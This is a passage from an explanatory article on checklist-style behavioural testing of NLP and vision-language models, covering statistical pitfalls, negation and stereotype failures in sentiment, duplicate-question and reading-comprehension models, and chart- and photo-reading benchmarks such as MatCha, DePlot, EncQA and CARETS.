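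A template that asks one question per chart avoids this kind of clustering, but the problem returns when the tester pools several templates that use the same charts. Similarly, if a text template produces 10,000 sentences from only ten negations, and the model's success depends only on the negation, the tester has in effect made ten observations. A failure rate of 30% would then mean the model can't handle three of the ten negations, but the ordinary formula would give a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

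### Picking the worst of many templates

Reports on checklists draw attention to the templates with the highest failure rates, but some of those rates are high partly by chance. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 20% on each of 33 templates, the number in Gupta and colleagues' chart checklist, and the tester runs 50 cases per template. The highest observed failure rate will be about 32% on average. A reader who sees only that template's result will wrongly think the model is especially weak there.

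Ordinary 95% confidence intervals offer little protection when a checklist has many templates. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so with 33 independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses is about 82%. Making each interval about 1.6 times as wide lowers that chance to about 5%. It is often easier to generate new cases for the worst template and report the failure rate on those alone. If the new cases use new images, the tester can also check whether the weakness extends beyond the original charts.

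Chance has little effect when a failure rate is extreme. On 50 cases, a model with a true failure rate of 20% could easily score 32% by chance, but it couldn't plausibly score 95%.

### Being right every time

Many models choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Miller treats this variation as noise and suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, is a poor substitute because it can change how the model behaves and bias the result.

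Averaging gives a better estimate of how often the model is right, but it hides whether the model is right every time. A common measure of consistency is pass^*k*, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) defines as the probability that a model succeeds on all of *k* runs. If the runs are independent, this is the single-run success rate raised to the power *k*.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. For example, two hypothetical models each average 97 correct answers on 100 questions. The first has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, so its pass^4, the expected share of questions answered correctly in all four runs, is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. The second always gets 94 questions right and has a 50% chance on each of the other six, so its pass^4 is 94.4%. The second model's failures are also much easier to find and study because they all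 come from those six questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer easy questions consistently. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related variants. Images appear in 79 of the families (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts.

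The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on the lenient measure, which requires only one correct answer in four tries. The weakest models also did well on the lenient measure, but one scored only 18.6% on the strict one.

A strict score is bound to be lower than a single-try score. Four runs of four variants make 16 answers, and a model passes a family only if all 16 are right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would pass only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the families. The best models passed many more than that, so their errors cluster in certain families and they answer most of the others correctly every time.

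The lenient score is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because repeated tries reward guessing. A model that guesses on a yes/no question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries. On a counting question with five plausible answers, the chance is still 59%.

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues also screened the starting questions and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four runs. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on everyday questions. The screening may also put those five models and closely related ones at a disadvantage, since it favours questions they find difficult.

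Rojas reports that the benchmark's confidence intervals come from resampling whole families, which accounts for the similarity between variants. With 136 families, a score near 86% has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Some of the differences among the best models could therefore be due to chance. A paired comparison would be more precise, because the models all answered the same questions.

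Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Only 58% of the questions include an image, so models got image questions wrong about twice as often as text questions. According to Rojas, misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

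Each starting question was meant to test a single ability, so that a failure would show which ability was lacking. One example, classified as colour identification, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To answer it, a model has to read the words, find the third letter of each, name the colours and list them in order. The model could fail at any of these steps, and a tester would need a separate template for each step to find out which one caused the failure.

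## What have checklists found in language models?

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three tasks where benchmark scores suggested that models were already as accurate as people: sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They tested the commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020, so the numbers are now out of date. They published only some of their tests, and for sentiment they chose ones with high failure rates. The results show where those models were weak, but the models may have performed very differently on a typical test.

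### Sentiment analysis

The sentiment tests covered three commercial services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two research models, BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. Ribeiro and colleagues used versions of the research models fine-tuned (trained further for one task) on sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset. On that dataset, BERT's accuracy was 92.7% and RoBERTa's was 94.8%. The table gives failure rates in per cent, with one example from each test.

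| Example and expected answer | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" (positive or neutral) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "This aircraft is not private" (neutral) | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (positive or neutral) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" (negative) | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
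| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" (positive) | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." (negative) | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |

The commercial services did worst when the negation was far from the word it applied to. They failed 90% to 100% of cases with the negation at the end of the sentence, and 98% to 100% when a neutral phrase separated the negation from the word. A system that mostly adds up positive and negative words would fail this way, though the tests can't show that the services worked like that.

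Details that should not matter also changed the services' answers. Replacing one place name with another changed 20.8% of Google's predictions, and adding a random web address or Twitter handle changed 24.8% of Amazon's.

BERT and RoBERTa had been trained on film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, while the companies advertised their services for social media. Even so, the two research models did better than the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require the answer "neutral". SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. The models' predictions rarely fell in that range. BERT failed on 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation, such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed on 81.8%. Their failures on "This aircraft is not private"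 are therefore weak evidence about how they handle negation.

Ribeiro and colleagues contrast how models handle negation in the benchmark and in templates, and the contrast is weaker for RoBERTa than for BERT. About 18% of SST-2's validation sentences contain a negation, and each model's accuracy on those was only about a point below its overall accuracy. BERT scored 91.5% on them but failed 84.8% of template cases with the negation at the end. RoBERTa scored 93.9%, and its worst failure rate on the negation templates was 30.2%, leaving out the test that requires "neutral". The two models' accuracy differed by 2.4 points on the benchmark sentences with negation, while their failure rates on the end-of-sentence template differed by almost 78 points.

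The fairness tests used sentences such as "I am a black woman", which should be neutral. The commercial services passed all of these tests. BERT always predicted negative sentiment when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive sentiment when it was "Asian" or "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the commercial services may still be unfair, just not enough to fail such simple tests.

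### The session with Microsoft's team

Microsoft's service failed every case with the negation at the end, even though its team already had an in-house benchmark for negation. The team also used public benchmarks, and added examples to the in-house one after fixing each round of bugs. The five-hour session with Ribeiro and colleagues left time to implement about 20 of the team's 30 or so tests.

The team proposed capabilities that CheckList did not include, such as handling paragraphs as well as single sentences. They also proposed recognizing sentiment that depends on what a customer expects, as when a hotel guest mentions that there was no air conditioning. They said they had tested some capabilities for the first time and others, including negation, more thoroughly than their benchmarks did. They planned to fix the bugs in the next version and to use CheckList routinely.

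The session is good evidence that experienced testers can find the method useful. It was not an independent trial, because Ribeiro worked at Microsoft Research and the researchers helped the team write its tests. The paper also gives no failure rates for the new tests, so readers can't tell how often the bugs occur.

### Duplicate questions

On the second task, spotting duplicate questions from Quora, BERT scored 91.1% on the benchmark and RoBERTa 91.3%, both above human accuracy. The table shows some of the failure rates that Ribeiro and colleagues reported.

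| Pair of questions | Same meaning? | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mark Wright a photographer? / an accredited photographer? | No | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / before 10pm? | No | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| What was her life before becoming an agent? / after becoming an agent? | No | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| How can I become a positive person? / a person who is not negative? | Yes | 81.6 | 88.6 |
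| Do you think he would reject her? / she would reject him? | No | 79.0 | 96.6 |
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Yes | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | No | 71.4 | 100.0 |

Two models with almost the same accuracy had very different weaknesses, which their benchmark scores did not show. BERT treated "before becoming" and "after becoming" as the same in every case, and RoBERTa never did.

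The last two rows are odd because RoBERTa failed every case of both tests. A model that ignored word order would pass the "related to" test and fail the "hurting" test, and a model that treated any reordering as a change of meaning would do the opposite, so neither shortcut explains RoBERTa's answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues think that the models relied too heavily on names, among other shortcuts, but the models used more than whether the names matched. When the researchers changed a name in only one of two duplicate questions, so that the questions were about different people or places, BERT still called 35.1% of the pairs duplicates and RoBERTa 30.1%.

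### Reading comprehension

For the third task, Ribeiro and colleagues used a large version of BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, with an F1 score of 93.2. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares some of its words with the reference answer. On the checklist, the model failed every case of five templates:

- It had to pick out who was *not* an actor from two people, an editor and an actor, and it chose the actor.
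- From "Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor", it concluded that Jeremy was also the more pessimistic.
- It could not match "he" and "she" to a man and a woman named in the previous sentence.
- It had the same trouble with "his" and "her".
- Given two friends, "the former" of whom was a teacher, it named the second.

The model also did badly on other templates, failing 82.4% of cases such as "There is a tiny purple box in the room", where it had to give the size and answered "purple". Yet swapping two neighbouring letters in real SQuAD questions changed its answer only 11.6% of the time. This gap probably exists because a model can often answer SQuAD questions by finding the sentence that resembles the question and copying a phrase of the right kind. The checklist's short texts contained two candidates of the same kind, so the model had to use the grammar to choose between them.

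One of the negation templates is "{first person} is not a {job}, {second person} is", followed by a question about who has the job. The doctor example from the previous section uses this template, and the result for secretaries is nearly the reverse.

| Job | Failure rate when the woman has the job | Failure rate when the man has the job |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

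The grammar is identical in all four cells. A tester who filled the slots only with female secretaries would have reported a 4% failure rate and concluded that the model handles negation well, while one who used only female doctors would have concluded that it can't handle negation at all. The model seems to have relied on stereotypes about who does which job, and these gave the right answer in half of the cells.

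### A checklist for one application

Other researchers soon wrote checklists for particular uses. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK* for models that detect hate speech. They chose its 29 tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful statement, and the other eleven use similar wording in non-hateful sentences. Five annotators labelled each case, and the final set of 3,728 includes only cases where at least four agreed with the answer key.

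Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The BERT models correctly classified 12.8% and 12.0% of negated hateful statements, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", as non-hateful, and Perspective 3.8%. All three also flagged most posts that quote a hateful statement to condemn it. A website that relied on them would risk removing posts that argue against hate. SiftNinja got 96.2% of the negated cases right, but it labeled almost everything harmless and caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

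The overall scores don't show much of this. Perspective scored highest of the four, at 76.6%, but 68.8% of the cases are hateful, so a program that labelled every post as hate would have scored 68.8%, higher than both BERT models.

### Do larger models pass?

Language models soon grew much larger than BERT and RoBERTa. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran CheckList's tests for duplicate questions and reading comprehension on 19 fine-tuned models with 60 million to about 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They trained each model three times and averaged the results.

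All 19 models scored above 89% on the duplicate-question benchmark. Their accuracy on the checklist varied much more and was as low as 51%, about chance, for the smallest OPT model. The checklist has 53 tests for this task, and the models reached 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of them. No model got above 60% on seven of the tests, which cover five capabilities.

Larger models generally did better, but the gains levelled off well short of a perfect score. Accuracy on some tests fell by 10% from one size to the next. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, on the duplicate questions, and neither did better than an 11-billion-parameter model from the older T5 family. They did not test the far larger models that companies were already selling, so they showed the levelling-off only for models of up to 13 billion parameters,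 each fine-tuned for a single task.

### Which failures have gone?

A search found no published rerun of CheckList's three original test sets on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear which templates still produce the failures found in 2020. Older reruns and newer tests suggest that models now pass most of the sentiment tests they used to fail, but still make errors on questions containing negation.

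The closest thing to a rerun is by Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*. They gave all three sets to models that work from written instructions, without fine-tuning them on each task. One of them was GPT-3.5 Turbo, in its March 2023 version. Their main results combine the benchmark score *a* with the average pass rate *p* on the checklist as a harmonic mean:

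*G* = 2*ap*/(*a* + *p*)

Because *a* can't exceed 1, *p* is at least *G*/(2 − *G*). GPT-3.5's combined score *G* for sentiment was 93.1%, so its average pass rate *p* was at least 87%. The same calculation for Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, gives at least 83% for sentiment, 78% for duplicate questions and 80% for reading comprehension. These are averages over many tests, so a few templates could still have failed completely. The tests had been public since 2020, and later models may have seen them in training.

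GPT-3.5's combined score for reading comprehension rose from 14.4% to 64.2% when the prompt included worked examples. The benchmark half of that score required the model's answer to match the reference exactly, so much of the increase probably came from showing the model how short its answers should be.

More recently, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran HateCheck on three fairly small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5-XL, and varied the definition of hate speech in the prompt. Changing the definition affected each model's scores differently, and more detailed definitions helped with implicit hate. A failure on HateCheck can therefore come partly from the prompt. Flan-T5 was the only model they could be sure had not been trained on HateCheck.

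In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) wrote new CheckList-style tests for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. After they added negations to chat messages, the models passed 78% to 90% of the sentiment cases, depending on the model and prompt. For yes/no questions with no background text, the models passed 60% to 68%. Each percentage is based on 50 cases, and some of the changes are dubious. Adding a negation is supposed to reverse the answer, but one example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing.

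*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about current models. It added a negation to questions from six existing datasets, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?". Any city other than Madrid would be a correct answer. Among questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the answer that the negated question had ruled out.

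BERT made much the same mistake in 2020, when it was asked who was not an actor and named the actor. The failure rate here is lower than BERT's 100%, but the two figures come from different questions and aren't directly comparable. People also seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues tried to limit this by checking that each negated question was grammatical and unambiguous.

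In the six open models tested, repetition was more common when the model was more confident of its original answer. Higher confidence should make an answer easier to avoid, so this suggests that the models were not using the information they had to work out what to exclude. On the two of the six datasets with questions about images, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 61.4% and 57.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 73.7% and 68.6%. Both models did better on these two datasets than on average across all six.

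*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on statements with the same meaning differs greatly depending on whether the negation is a prefix, such as "un-", or the word "not". A template that uses only one of these forms could therefore miss a model's weakness with the other.

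## What did a checklist find in models that read charts?

Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Utah, the University of Pennsylvania and Bloomberg, presented their chart checklist at a workshop in November 2024. They tested two models built specifically for charts. Both failed almost every question about colour, and one also failed almost every question about whether a chart was a bar chart or a line chart. Random guessing would have done much better, so poor chart reading is probably not the only cause.

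### The two models

MatCha is an end-to-end model, which takes in a picture and writes the answer. It has about 300 million parameters and accepts only images, so the question is printed as a header above the chart. Liu, Piccinno and colleagues (2022) built MatCha by further training a model that had learned to reconstruct the code of web pages from screenshots. In 40% of the new training examples, the model had to recover a chart's data table or the code that drew the chart, and in another 40% it had to solve maths problems. The remaining 20% were more screenshots. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about charts.

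*DePlot* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) splits the task of answering questions about charts between two models. The first, also called DePlot, converts the chart into a text table, and the second, a language model, answers the question from that table without seeing the chart. Gupta and colleagues paired DePlot with Flan-UL2, a language model with 20 billion parameters, so their DePlot results reflect both models.

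DePlot's table contains names and values but no colours. In one example from Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, the question was whether the average of the "identity theft" bars was greater than the highest grey bar. With no way to identify the grey column, the language model used the light blue one and answered "yes", which happened to be correct. Another language model, which answered by writing a short program, used a different number and got the question wrong.

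### What ChartQA had shown

Both models already had scores on ChartQA, a widely used benchmark. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) uses charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 of the questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from summaries of Statista charts. The test set has 1,250 questions of each kind. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the answer key, but any other answer has to match exactly.

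Masry and colleagues discarded generated questions whose answer was not in the chart's data table, so most of the remaining ones ask for a single value or label. By contrast, in a sample of 300 human-written questions, 76% required combining operations such as sums and comparisons, and 44% referred to a visual feature such as the colour or length of a bar.

The table shows the accuracy that Gupta and colleagues measured, in per cent.

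| Model | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| MatCha | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| DePlot with Flan-UL2 | 69.4 | 22.4 |

These versions of the models are weaker than the ones their developers reported. Liu, Piccinno and colleagues measured 90.2% and 38.2% for MatCha. Gupta and colleagues had less computing power and trained on six examples at a time rather than the original 256, which may explain some of the gap. DePlot's developers reached 67.6% on the human-written questions by combining it with much larger language models.

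A developer would conclude from these scores that MatCha is somewhat better than DePlot and that both struggle with questions written by people. The scores don't show which abilities the models lack.

### The failure rates

Gupta and colleagues ran their 33 templates on 400 charts but published results for only nine tests, so the other templates may have had quite different failure rates. The table shows the published failure rates in per cent. The v2 columns show versions of the models with extra training aimed at the weaknesses the checklist found.

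| Test | MatCha | DePlot | MatCha-v2 | DePlot-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a certain colour present? | 98.9 | 99.5 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| Is it a bar plot or a line plot? | 99.4 | 74.9 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| Find an entry's name | 33.9 | 1.6 | 31.2 | 1.8 |
| Find an entry's value | 63.5 | 0.8 | 25.6 | 1.1 |
| Find a value after sorting the bars | 13.3 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 1.5 |
| Find a value after adding an irrelevant bar | 35.0 | 1.1 | 31.2 | 1.1 |
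| Sum | 99.5 | 45.8 | 62.3 | 44.5 |
| Largest value | 16.3 | 15.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Average and comparison | 83.4 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.0 |

The clearest result is that DePlot read values from charts much more reliably than MatCha. MatCha failed 63.5% of the value questions and DePlot failed 0.8%, even though MatCha had higher ChartQA scores. A developer who chose between them by those scores would have picked the wrong model for extracting numbers from charts like these.

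If DePlot reads each value correctly 99.2% of the time, it should read both values correctly in about 98% of questions that add two of them. DePlot and the language model paired with it still failed 45.8% of the sums, so the language model probably caused most of the failures, and a better one might fix them without any change to DePlot. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates reading from calculating more directly, using ChartQA questions about two values.

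Both models did much better at finding the largest value. For MatCha, this may be because picking out the tallest bar doesn't require reading its height from the axis.

The results for altered charts are harder to interpret. MatCha failed 63.5% of the value questions on the original charts, but only 13.3% after Gupta and colleagues sorted the bars and 35.0% after they added an irrelevant one. MatCha therefore did much better with an irrelevant bar, yet Gupta and colleagues state that adding a bar reduces performance. The most likely explanation is that the tests asked different questions. To measure the effect of an alteration, a tester has to ask the same question about the original and altered charts.

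### Why would a model do worse than guessing?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models failed on colour and chart type because their training didn't force them to learn about a chart's appearance. This is partly right. The tables DePlot learns to produce contain no colours. MatCha's training included some drawing code, but Liu, Piccinno and colleagues note that the code mostly relied on default settings and did not specify features such as colour. When they analysed ChartQA questions, MatCha did worse than PaLI, a general vision-language model with 17 billion parameters, on questions about colour, shape and location.

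MatCha failed 98.9% of questions such as "Is there a bar of orange color in the given chart?". A model that can't recognise colours should end up guessing, and guessing between "yes" and "no" fails about half the time. If the correct answers were evenly split between the two, MatCha would have had to recognise colours almost perfectly to pick the wrong one that often.

More likely, something about the test raised the failure rates. The published results aren't enough to determine what it was, so the explanations below are inferences.

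One possibility is that the scoring rejected correct answers worded differently from the key. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Is it a bar plot or line plot?", the key is "bar", and the model wrongly answers "line plot". A correct answer in the same wording would be "bar plot", which would also fail if the scoring required an exact match. Gupta and colleagues define a failure as an answer that does not match the expected output, but do not say how strict the match had to be.

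The models may also have given the wrong kind of answer. A language model that looks for "orange" in a table with no colours might reply with a country name or say that it can't tell. Either reply fails whether the expected answer is "yes" or "no".

An unbalanced answer key could have had the same effect. If nearly all the colour questions were about absent colours, a model that always answered "yes" would fail nearly all of them. In one published failure that fits this pattern, the model answered "yes" when asked about a blue bar in a chart that had none. Similarly, if nearly all the charts were bar charts, a model that always answered "line" would fail nearly all the chart-type questions. In the part of ChartQA with human-written questions, 507 of the 786 charts from Our World in Data are bar charts and the rest are line charts. With that mix, always answering "line" would fail about 65%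 of the time. The checklist's 400 charts could include a larger share of bar charts, because the tests with sorted and added bars need them.

A later study shows how much the form of an answer can affect a model's score. For *ChartProbe* (2026), Khoshnoodi and Bargal wrote 26 templates for bar charts and calculated the answers from the code and data behind each chart. Eight of the templates test perception, for example by asking whether the leftmost bar is taller than the rightmost. Four of those eight have only two possible answers, so if each template came up equally often, a model that guessed on those four and got the rest wrong would score about 25% on perception. Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.2% and LLaVA-1.6 scored 0.3%.

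The scoring ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required yes/no answers to match the key exactly. Khoshnoodi and Bargal published some of the models' answers, and several contained the right information but failed because the model wrote a sentence instead of a single word. In other cases the model reasoned step by step and never gave a final answer. After fine-tuning on perception questions, LLaVA's score rose from 0.3% to 71.6%, and part of that gain almost certainly came from learning to answer in the expected format.

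Khoshnoodi and Bargal nonetheless treat LLaVA's original score of 0.3% as evidence that it could not read the charts. It may well have read them badly, but a model answering "yes" or "no" at random would have scored far higher.

Gupta and colleagues could largely settle how many failures on their own checklist came from the wording by publishing the models' raw answers and the number of cases with each answer key. Readers could then count replies such as "bar plot".

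### The repair

Gupta and colleagues used the checklist to design three extra training tasks. In the first, the model had to describe a chart's appearance, including its type, its title and the colour of each bar. In the second, it had to give summary statistics, such as the mean and maximum. In the third, it had to say whether one entry was greater than, smaller than or equal to another. They trained MatCha and DePlot for one pass through charts from ChartQA's training set. They left out the comparison task for DePlot because the model only produces tables. They call the resulting models MatCha-v2 and DePlot-v2.

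MatCha's failure rate was 98.9% on colour and 99.4% on chart type, and MatCha-v2 reduced these to 15.6% and 2.2%. MatCha-v2 was also better at reading values and adding them, though it still failed 62.3% of the sums.

It is unclear how much of this came from better perception. A model that practises naming the chart type learns which words to use as well as how to tell a bar from a line, so either could explain MatCha's improvement. DePlot's drop in failures on colour, from 99.5% to 23.5%, is better evidence that the extra training supplied missing information. The same language model wrote the answers before and after the training, both times without access to the charts, so the colours presumably reached it through DePlot's output. Strict scoring can't have been the only problem on colour, unless Gupta and colleagues also changed the prompt or the scoring.

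The paper's results show three small exceptions to its claim that failure rates fell "across all template and question types". All three are for DePlot-v2, whose failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.8% for finding names, from 0.8% to 1.1% for finding values and from 15.2% to 16.1% for finding the largest value. These increases are weak evidence of harm. If each test had about 400 cases, they would amount to roughly one, one and four extra failures, which could easily be chance.

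On ChartQA, the gains were much smaller. MatCha's accuracy rose by 1.3 points on generated questions, to 78.3%, and by 1.4 points on human-written ones, to 30.1%. DePlot's rose by 2.1 and 1.8 points. With 1,250 questions in each set, differences of this size could be due to chance, although all four went in the same direction. MatCha gained more, 3.8 points, on PlotQA, a separate benchmark with templated questions. The 1.7-point average improvement in the paper's abstract matches the mean of these three MatCha gains and a 0.4-point gain on OpenCQA, which is scored by overlap with a reference text.

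One reason for the small effect on ChartQA is that few of its questions are about the features that improved most. Liu, Piccinno and colleagues classified 100 ChartQA questions by hand, discarded seven with faulty answers, and found that 7.5% of the rest concerned colour, shape or location. They pointed out that MatCha's weakness on these questions therefore barely affected its overall score. (The share is lower than the 44% of human-written questions that Masry and colleagues found to mention visual features, partly because the sample included generated questions.)

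Even so, if MatCha's 83-point improvement on the colour template had carried over fully to 7.5% of the questions, accuracy would have risen by about six points. The actual gain was less than a quarter of that. MatCha may already have answered some of those questions correctly, and many of them probably require more than noticing a colour. Finding the highest grey bar, for example, also requires reading and comparing several values.

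### Later models

Gupta and colleagues measured failure rates for two specialised models from 2022. Running so many cases on large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost too much, so evidence about newer models has to come from other tests.

The closest comparison from 2025 is *EncQA* (Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,250 templated questions about 2,076 artificial charts. It crossed eight tasks, such as reading a value or finding an outlier, with six visual encodings. An encoding is the visual feature that carries the data, such as the length of a bar, the area of a circle or the lightness of a colour. *EncQA* tested nine models, and the table gives some of the accuracy figures for GPT-4o.

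| Task | Bar length | Circle or square area | Lightness of colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a value | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| Find the largest or smallest | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Calculate the average | 40% | 16% | 16% |

Like MatCha, GPT-4o was good at finding extremes but bad at reading values and calculating with them. It scored 38% on bar length, but a model that ignored the chart and always answered "50" would have scored about the same. This is because Mukherjee and colleagues drew the values from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and accepted answers within 5% of the true value.

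Recognising colours was no longer a general weakness. GPT-4o was right 96% of the time when counting the marks of a given colour, which requires telling the colours apart, but only 4% of the time when giving the average number of marks per colour. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem before answering, scored 78% on those averages. Most models in the main experiment could write only 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for calculation. When Mukherjee and colleagues let GPT-4o write out its reasoning, it improved on several tasks that combine counting with a further step, but not on most combinations of task and encoding.

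These differences barely showed on ChartQA. GPT-4o reportedly scored 85.7% on it and InternVL2-26B, an open model, scored 84.9%, but on EncQA they scored 67% and 54%. Mukherjee and colleagues judged that 81% of ChartQA's 1,250 human-written test questions could be answered from text printed in the image. A model that reads printed numbers well can therefore do well on ChartQA even if it is poor at judging the length of a bar.

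EncQA also has misleading averages. When the models had to find the colour or shape with an unusual number of marks, several scored about 50%. They were right almost every time if the outlier had fewer marks than the others and wrong almost every time if it had more. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased in what they treat as an outlier. A checklist with separate templates for the two cases would have shown the difference immediately.

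By 2026, the best general models did well on tests designed for people. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash a modified 53-question chart-reading test, with new charts and questions so that the models could not rely on memory. All three scored above the human level reported in earlier research, but they were poor at recognising misleading charts unless the prompt gave them strong guidance.

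A model can also score well on ordinary charts without using the legend, the key that links each colour or marker to a name. If legends usually list the lines in the order they appear in the plot, the model can match them by position and ignore the colours. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing the legend while keeping the underlying data the same. Some changes, such as reordering the entries, should not affect the answer, while others, such as swapping the colours assigned to two names, should. Models were much better at keeping an answer when it should stay the same than at updating it when it should change. They could often read a legend correctly and still connect a name to the wrong line or bar.

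## What have checklists found in models that look at photographs?

In 2022, two groups built large checklists for models that look at photographs. CARETS, by Jimenez and colleagues, tests models that answer questions, and VL-CheckList, by Zhao and colleagues, tests how well models match captions to images. The models in both studies are long out of date, but the results still show that an average score can hide large weaknesses. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show which of these weaknesses remain.

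### How CARETS makes its pairs

Jimenez and colleagues used the scene graphs of 10,696 validation images from GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs. The graphs include 1,536 kinds of object and 603 attributes. Some of their nearly 200 templates are for questions about whether an object is present, whether two objects are both present ("and"), whether at least one of two is present ("or"), or whether an object has a certain attribute. In others, the model has to pick an object, attribute or action from two or three options.

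For a question whose answer is "yes", the program fills the slots from the image's scene graph. For a "no" question, it picks an object that would be plausible in the scene but is not in the graph or part of a listed object. If the graph lists a car, the program doesn't use "tyre", because the annotator may have left out a tyre that is visible in the image.

The program then alters each question or its image to make a pair. Five of the six tests alter the question, and the other blurs, masks or crops away everything in the image except the object the question is about. Each photograph in that test has five altered versions, so this test accounts for about two thirds of the more than 190,000 pairs.

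Jimenez and colleagues report three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions, original and altered, that the model answers correctly. Self-consistency is the share of pairs in which the two answers match in an invariance test or differ in a directional expectation test, whether or not they are correct. Comprehensive accuracy, as before, is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct.

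The table gives these scores as percentages for LXMERT, the most accurate of the six models. LXMERT runs an object detector on the photograph, then combines the detected regions with the words of the question.

| Example of the change | Accuracy | Self-consistency | Comprehensive accuracy | People's comprehensive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | 67.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 85.3 |
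| "a van or a truck" to "a truck or a van" | 63.3 | 71.0 | 51.0 | 78.8 |
| "a green jacket" to "any green clothes" | 85.7 | 83.5 | 77.4 | 94.0 |
| "short" to "long" | 79.5 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| "any apples" to "no apples" | 52.3 | 28.1 | 17.0 | 74.5 |

### Negation and the order of options

A model that ignores the word "no" gives the same answer to questions about "any apples" and "no apples", so it gets exactly one of each pair right. Its accuracy is 50% however well it recognises apples, and its comprehensive accuracy is zero. A model that guessed each answer separately would also have an accuracy of 50%, but it would get both questions right in 25% of pairs.

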